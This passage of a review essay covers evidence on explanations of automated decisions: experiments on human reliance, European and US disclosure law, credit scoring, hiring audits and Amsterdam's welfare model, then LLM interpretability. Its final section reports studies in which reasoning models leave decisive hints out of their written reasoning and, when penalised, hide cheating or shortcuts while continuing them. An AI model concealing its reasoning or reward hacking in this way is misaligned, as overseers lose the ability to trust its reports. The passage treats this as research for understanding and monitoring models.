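| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have helped a little or not at all, and they are unlikely to have undone most of the damage from the bias.

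Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers had trained to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps of the X-ray, which highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, that have nothing to do with pneumonia. A clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were irrelevant, work out that the model was responding to age, and then discount its prediction. A sentence saying "the prediction is high because the patient is over 80" would have spared the clinician most of that work, but the researchers did not test one.

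Specialists gained little from heat maps even when the model was useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with heat maps as well, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, which means much of the other evidence on doctors is weak.

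### More confidence without more accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. Participants chose an answer, then could change it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heat map or a paragraph written by a language model.

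| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy and left their confidence about the same. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence without much change in accuracy, so they became surer of answers that were wrong about half the time. Since everyone saw the explanation last, some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time. A group that got a third look without an explanation would have shown how much.

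Cohen and colleagues then gave similar puzzles to 100 other people, each of whom worked alone or with one kind of help. Those who worked alone got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answers got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. Scores did not differ significantly between people who saw only the answer and people who also saw an explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities.

Explanations can't do much if people don't read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict which university students would drop out. In one explanation, the team hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people made their final choice less than five seconds after seeing the AI's advice.

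The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen. People generally spent only about half as long on the advice when it matched their first choice. This saves time, but it also makes an explanation unlikely to expose a mistake that the person and the AI share.

Participants' accuracy in this study still rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's advice to 72.3% afterward. The explanations may not have caused the rise, because the figures include 72 people, out of 283, who saw no explanation, and the AI itself was right in 73% of cases.

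### Explanations that are cheap to check

A busy person has little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as much work as doing the task. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh that effort against the benefit of a correct answer, and over-rely less when more is at stake. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites related work which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they are easy to understand. For example, a loan officer can check "the file shows three late payments" against the file in seconds, but she can't quickly do the same with a chart of 45 small contributions to a score.

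Cohen and colleagues obtained a strongly favourable result when they moved from visual puzzles to LSAT questions. Eighty people each answered ten questions with help from an AI that got six right and four wrong. The table compares people who saw only the AI's answers with those who also saw explanations written by the language model.

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
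| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| **Correct overall** | **48.5%** | **72.5%** |

These explanations improved both kinds of decision, and people who saw them did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. A likely reason is that readers can easily check a written argument about a short text against the text itself. A written description of a pattern of shapes helps them less.

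Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit on LSAT questions. The explanations may account for the difference, because another group in the newer study saw the expert-written arguments from the earlier study and got only 55.5% right. Each group had just 20 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even with the better explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

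*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who wanted to win. They formed teams with AI systems in two tournaments. For some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two AI suggestions would have scored only 77.6%. When their first answer was correct, the teams switched to a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time.

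Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with a 12% increase in how often players dropped a wrong answer. Players could check these explanations against the question they had just heard. The correlation may not be causal, because the AIs may have cited clues more often when they knew the answer. Players also favoured explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's words, although how well an explanation showed understanding of the question better predicted whether its answer was right. When players revised an answer, explanations were the reason in only 4.4% of cases. In more than half, players chose an answer on which the AIs agreed.

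### Thinking first, and knowing where a model fails

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the system and those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. Designers who take the second approach often use *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first.

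Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Zana Buçinca and her co-authors compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. The designs reduced over-reliance more, but participants liked them less, so a bank that chose by staff preference could easily pick the wrong one. Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance, along with giving people a second opinion. They report no clear effect from explanations based on features or examples. The third apartment experiment fits this pattern, since visible weights did no harm once people had made their own estimates.

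Spillner and colleagues cite another study in which people who had already made a decision were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards. Lower agreement is an improvement only when the AI is wrong, so experimenters need to check that they have not replaced over-reliance with under-reliance.

People can also learn when to follow a model without learning how it works. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people whether certain Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. They gave most participants advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. They also trained a small decision tree to group people by where the model tended to make mistakes. Some participants saw how often the model was right about similar people next to each prediction.

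Participants who saw the model's error record broken down by type of case, like the separate figures for salaried and self-employed applicants, were better able to tell when to follow the model. So were participants who saw its confidence in each prediction, though the error record seemed to help slightly more.

However, the accuracy figures could be misleading. The researchers chose the cases so that the figure was suitably low for half of the model's mistakes and falsely reassuring for the other half. A real bank would not know this proportion in advance.

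### Correcting a model's intermediate steps

Some neural networks first identify features that people have names for, then base their predictions on those features. For instance, a network that examines skin images might identify whether "plaque" or "scale" is present before predicting whether a growth is malignant. A doctor who disagrees about whether scale is present can change that feature's value and see whether the diagnosis changes. In automated tests, correcting the features a network had misidentified made its final predictions more accurate.

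Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested whether people would get the same benefit. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. Seven of them made 93 adjustments to the network's entries, but only 14 changed its diagnosis. Clinicians who made adjustments were right 78.6% of the time, and those who made none were right 78.0% of the time. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

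The team also asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play blackjack with a network that read the cards and recommended a move. Seeing what the network had read, such as the total of the player's hand, did help. With an accurate network, players chose the right move 91.0% of the time if they saw what it had read and 84.6% if they saw only its recommendation. With a less accurate network, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. This is another explanation that takes almost no effort to check, because the cards are on the screen.

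Letting players correct the reading did not significantly improve accuracy further. Players often made the network's entries more accurate without improving its recommendation, which suggests that the network did not use those entries as the players would have. Among players who could correct the less accurate network, those who did so were right more often than those who did not (84.3% versus 75.7%). The same was true in another group that also saw saliency maps (86.6% versus 83.5%). But players chose whether to make corrections, so those who made them may simply have been more careful.

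Furby and colleagues also describe an earlier system that recommended documents and let users edit its profile of their interests. The edits improved its recommendations by 20% to 47%. Corrections probably work best in cases like this, where the person has information that the model lacks.

### From online volunteers to experts and regulators

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used laypeople and seven used a simulated AI. Such studies isolate causes well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could attribute their results to the visible weights because they assigned thousands of people at random and kept the predictions the same. They could not have done this with a few dozen mortgage specialists at different banks. The results of such studies probably apply best to people who know little about a task, make many quick decisions and have little to lose from a mistake.

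Experiments on laypeople are a poorer guide to how experts use explanations, because experts know more about the cases and may notice when an explanation makes no sense. The evidence on experts is mixed. Trivia players rarely gave up a correct answer because of an AI's advice, but clinicians did much worse with a biased model, whether or not they saw its heat maps. The clinicians were answering a survey. In a hospital they could have examined the patient or asked a colleague, but they would also have had less time.

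Practice may matter as much as expertise. Over the trivia tournaments, teams went from picking the right AI 27.1% of the time to 75.0% when two AIs disagreed. They found out quickly whether each final answer was correct, but a loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted. None of these experiments followed people for months, so they cannot show whether a loan officer would discover a model's faults over time or stop looking for them.

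These experiments resemble regulators' work even less. An auditor may have weeks to examine one model, run it on her own cases and question its developers, rather than a quarter of an hour to decide 50 cases. To test whether explanations help auditors, researchers would have to give them a mixture of sound and faulty models and count the faults they found and the false alarms they raised. To test whether explanations help applicants, researchers would need a different experiment that measured whether people who received an explanation were more likely to get a mistaken refusal overturned.

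## What happened when laws and companies disclosed how systems decide

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whom the courts call CK, wanted to know how the firm had judged her, whereas most experiments on explanations test whether they help people decide when to follow a model. She had a legal right to information, and her case shows what such a right can achieve and how long it can take.

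### What a refused customer can ask for in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

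Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble. In 2016 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave people no such right, and that legislators had removed it from the binding text during drafting. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman thought the GDPR created one. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles wanted lawyers to argue less about the phrase and more about what the articles require.

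In CK's case, Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information, and the firm went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough. The judgment became final, but the firm told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done its duty. CK sued again. By then the firm's information appeared to be wrong, because the score it had shown her indicated very good credit.

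The Viennese court asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert listed the personal data the firm had used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert added that, to let CK check this information, the firm should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the EU's highest court how much of this the GDPR required.

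In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. However complex the system is, a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data the system used. A company cannot meet this duty just by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result.

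This suits someone who cannot read a formula, but she has to trust the company to be honest. The expert had wanted CK to be able to check the company's account against other people's scores. Under the ruling, she can check her own data, which the GDPR lets her see in full, but she has no comparable way to check whether the company combined them as it says. She also cannot easily test what would have changed the decision, since she cannot apply again with a different age or address.

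The Court left that check to data protection authorities and other courts. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Kroll and his co-authors similarly suggested that a judge could open a bank's sealed rule. This kind of review works only if the authority or court has staff who can understand what they receive.

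The Court of Justice does not itself settle the dispute, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK's case therefore went back to Vienna, more than five years after an Austrian court had found in her favour.

### Refusals that a person signs

A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each automated decision. The Court had partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), a score counts as an automated decision under the ruling if it largely determines whether someone gets a contract.

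In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, no matter how much of the decision was automated. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Lenders generally give no more than four reasons from a standard list, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits. The rule still applies in 2026.

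Such a notice gives an applicant concrete information, but the rule requires the "principal" reasons without specifying which comparison determines them. The bank could therefore truthfully tell the applicant who scored 16 that her main problem was debt, or that it was late payments. The notice also doesn't have to state how much less debt would have been enough for approval, as a counterfactual would.

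Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a further right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, so there is little evidence yet of how Article 86 works in practice.

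### Having to explain without the evidence

Dun & Bradstreet did not want to say how it had scored CK, but other organisations may be unable to explain their decisions. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published by Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot in November 2026, describes organisations that must explain a decision but do not hold the evidence they need. A lender might use a model that one company trained, another hosts and a third has connected to the lender's files. Such a lender's logs often record the system's inputs and outputs but leave out the version of the model, the documents it retrieved or the threshold for approval. If a supplier updates the model, the system may behave differently from when the lender tested it.

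This is a serious problem under the Court's ruling, because an organisation has to describe the procedure it "actually applied". A bank without these records could run the applicant's file through today's version of the model and explain that result, but the explanation might not be true of the version that refused her. The bank lacks what Creel calls run transparency, which is knowledge of what happened on one occasion. It could have had most of that knowledge at little expense by keeping better logs and requiring its suppliers to do the same.

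Jankov and Piernot explain how the gap arises, but not how common it is. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes a related gap in medicine, where it is not always clear who must validate, monitor and correct an AI system after a hospital buys it.

### A credit agency publishes its criteria

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany. Its new score gives each person points on twelve criteria, for a total between 100 and 999. According to PwC Legal, the older method used about 250 data points, and the new one gives a person 264 points for having no record of payment problems. Customers and companies now see the same score. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

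vzbv examined complaints that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's scores had fallen when the system changed although their finances had not. One man with more than €300,000 available and no debts scored 695 and could not see why. People who asked SCHUFA about their own case sometimes got a general description of the method, and one who wrote to ask for a correction got no reply at all. Another wanted to correct how long he had lived at his address, and SCHUFA asked for an official certificate that he would have to pay for.

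vzbv selected especially striking cases and warns that they cannot show how common these problems are. But they do show what people can do with a published rule. Several of those who complained objected to particular criteria. One lost points for regularly switching to cheaper providers, and another asked what a person's flat has to do with their finances. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated the short credit history normal at that age as a risk. People could hardly have made such precise objections to a secret method with 250 data points. SCHUFA has said that it is working on the problem with switching providers.

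A shop may also turn a customer down on the basis of an older score, so the twelve criteria she can see for the published score may not explain the refusal. SCHUFA reports in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that only about a quarter of the companies that used its older scores have moved to the new one, and it expects about half to have done so by the end of 2026.

### Bias audits in New York

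Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test them every year, and to post a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

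If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. American regulators treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination, but only as a rule of thumb. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio can still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets this test, so two of them could use the same model and only one would have to publish an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law,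 a situation the paper calls "null compliance". Employers also have a reason not to publish, because a bad ratio could help a rejected candidate sue under federal law.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had made public by early November 2024. They found 116, and 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But it was often impossible to tell what an audit meant for the employer that posted it. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring data. About one report in six used invented "test data", and some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which tends to make a tool look fair to every group even if it isn't.

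Missing information was a more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing and they all belong to one group, then

selected / (applied + x) ≤ group's true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.08. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would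 be 28%.

The city enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but few candidates can tell whether they have grounds for one. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

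Local Law 144 was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) compared it with newer rules in Illinois. Since January 2026, Illinois has required notice about AI in employment decisions and has explicitly banned its discriminatory use. A candidate there can say that an employer broke the rule, but under Local Law 144 she only gets a number and needs another law to challenge it.

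### What technology companies choose to publish

In January 2026 the social network X published code for the feed that recommends posts to its users. An earlier release in 2023 contained many hand-coded rules. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X has since removed these rules and now ranks posts with a neural network that predicts which ones a user will like, reply to or share.

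Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that the release left out the training data, the final model and, apparently, the weightings that decide how far a post spreads. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the institute, says that earlier versions revealed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, the network's owner. Readers could point to that part of the code and object to it, but in the new version any such preference would be hidden in the weights. Wiedemann also believes that the network favours angry and right-wing posts because they attract more reactions. Testing this would require comparing what the feed shows with what people post, since the published code isn't enough to tell.

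Researchers have tried to measure how much developers disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) continues a series that scores companies out of 100 on whether they publish particular facts, such as how much energy they used to train a model. Ten companies scored an average of 37 in October 2023, according to Stanford CRFM (2024), the university centre that runs the index.

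For the next edition, the researchers asked companies to report on the same 100 points. Fourteen companies took part, and the average score rose to 58, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). Each disclosed information on about 16 points that it had not made public before. The index fairly clearly caused these disclosures, since the companies made them at the researchers' request.

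The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell to 41 across 13 companies in December 2025, although IBM scored 95. The researchers had changed the list of criteria and made several points harder to earn, so the fall does not prove that companies had become more secretive. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared the other six. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it.

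IBM's high score shows that it published a lot, but not that anyone used the information or that its model is better than others. Each report also covers one model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since released newer ones.

### A readable model that Amsterdam abandoned

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a system to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the kind of readable model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It had 15 features, including the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. When the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city handed them over immediately.

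Amsterdam first tried its welfare fraud model on recent applications and had investigators recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
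| Share of all applicants who were flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model had no feature for nationality, so this difference came from how its 15 features varied between the groups. Someone who read every curve in the model would not have seen the difference, which the city found by comparing outcomes.

The table also shows why being able to read a model cannot settle whether a decision is fair. Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but the model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant. If the groups differ in how often applications need investigating, no adjustment can make all the measures equal. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation can be distressing, and officials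 can demand bank statements or visit people at home.

To reduce the model's bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, and the gap almost disappeared. But when it ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the pilot that November.

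Lighthouse Reports had the model and the code, but could not check the bias without knowing what had happened to real applicants. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing their records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals. The journalists found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city had not examined. They had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

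Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advise it on welfare. After members objected, the city used fewer features and dropped age. The Participation Council still wanted the city to abandon the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

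After the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Abandoning the model did not address that bias, and the city has several times postponed the report it promised on the problem.

### What the cases show about causes

SCHUFA began making its methods more open before the 2023 European ruling, so the European rulings probably did not prompt its new score, though they may have sped up the reform. According to BIIA, the agency's head, Tanja Birkholz, started this work shortly after she took office, about five years before the new score. The Paypers' *Schufa launches score simulator for credit rating transparency* (2022) reports an early step, an online tool that showed people which factors affect their rating.

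Rotterdam is a similar case. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* says that the city discontinued its welfare fraud model in 2023 after Lighthouse Reports exposed its biases. But *Rotterdam Risk Score* says that the city used the scores only between 2017 and 2021. If so, the investigations based on the scores had already ended before the exposé, though it may have persuaded the city to give up the model for good.

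The evidence of a cause is better in Amsterdam, because the official responsible gave his reasons. Rutger Groot Wassink told the city council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot with such bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. He expected to answer to what Bovens calls a forum, one that would see the figures. But the model had also failed to reduce investigations, and he might have stopped the pilot for that reason alone.

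Case studies like these can show that disclosure sometimes contributes to a correction, but not how often. Journalists and consumer groups choose striking cases, and Amsterdam opened its files when it was confident in its model. The most convincing examples are also narrow. The Participation Council objected to particular features, and Amsterdam removed them. The State Comptroller found specific failures, which a city agency agreed to fix. In both cases, someone with a specific complaint dealt directly with an organisation willing to respond. CK also had a specific complaint, and a final judgment in her favour, but for years nobody made Dun & Bradstreet comply.

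Researchers could get stronger evidence from SCHUFA. Companies are switching to its published score at different times, so researchers could compare how often customers get mistakes corrected before and after each company switches. They would have to account for companies choosing when to switch, since those that switch early may also handle complaints well.

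## Whether large language models can be understood from their stated reasons or their internals

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. If a bank used one to assess loan applications, it could ask the model why it had recommended a refusal and get a fluent, specific answer. But European law requires the bank to describe the procedure it "actually applied", and the model's answer might not do that.

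The bank's engineers could also look inside the model. Each of its layers computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, for every word in a text. Anyone who runs the model can record them all, but interpreting them is much harder because of the mismatch Burrell described between what training produces and how people reason.

### Written reasoning and what it leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This could be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the reasoning becomes part of the model's input and can affect the answer. But it doesn't always do so. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and the answer often stayed the same.

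In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models mention what influences their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model chose C without the hint and A with it, the hint had probably made the difference. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the models were not omitting it to be brief.

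This is good evidence that written reasoning can leave out a decisive influence, because the researchers had planted the influence themselves. It is weaker evidence about hard problems. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to get it right, which makes those steps harder to leave out. That need is shrinking, however. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

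Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a model penalised for writing about cheating could learn to hide its intention and keep cheating. Google describes a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have overestimated the model's improvement. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Baker and colleagues also advise against strong training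 pressure on it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. When asked how it got this, it describes the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and found that the model uses a different method. One part of it estimates the sum as 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combines these to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

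The model's explanation correctly shows why 95 is the right answer, but not how the model reached it. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and learned to add in some other way. Similarly, a bank's model could give good reasons for refusing an applicant, even if those reasons had nothing to do with its recommendation.

Lindsey and his colleagues could check their account by changing the model's internal state. In another example, they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their tracing suggested that the model first represented Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When they suppressed the pattern for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the pattern did, the swap would probably not have produced that answer.

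Šekrst and Geld point out that the patterns came from a second, more readable network that the researchers had trained to imitate the first. Rudin's objection to explanations based on imitations therefore applies here too. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so the test did not depend entirely on the imitation. The method also takes a lot of human work for each prompt, so it is impractical for a model that answers millions of questions a day.

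### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool whose results anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers run some text through the model they want to study and record its activation at one point, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
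2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives this list of numbers in place of a word and writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only those passages and tries to produce the original list of numbers.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its list closer to the original, and rewards the verbalizer for passages that lead to a close match.

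The researchers measure the match with

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. The tools for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure doesn't require the passages to make sense to a person, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. They acknowledge that Claude's guesses introduce unknown biases. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the passages, shuffled them and translated them into French. The score fell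 only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The tool helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The passages mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They confirmed this when they found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

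### Why a close match does not make the text true

A description can identify something correctly and still be wrong about it. If someone at a party points out "the dentist in the red coat", her friend will find the right woman even if the woman is actually a lawyer. Šekrst and Geld argue that natural language autoencoders have the same weakness. Suppose one generates the claims that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the first claim, the second could be false without lowering the score.

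Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested part of this by deleting individual claims from the passages. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated false claims. Both patterns were noisy. The score therefore depends partly on whether claims are true, but false claims that are close to the truth can also raise it. The experiment covered only claims about the text the model was reading, which researchers can check, and not claims about what the model was doing with that text, which would be needed to explain its behaviour.

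The tool produces false details. Its description of one text quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear there. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests that such details may come partly from language patterns the verbalizer has learned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout Anthropic's training of the tool. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several points in a text, so Anthropic's researchers mostly read the tool's output for themes.

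Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the passages became vague and full of hedges. The method works only for claims that someone can check against the text.

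Researchers can test some of the other claims by editing a passage. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the tool's description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model's rhyme changed accordingly about half the time, which shows that the activation influenced the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this but note that such a test does not show whether the activation was a plan, a belief or just a tendency towards certain words.

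### Whether the text reveals causes

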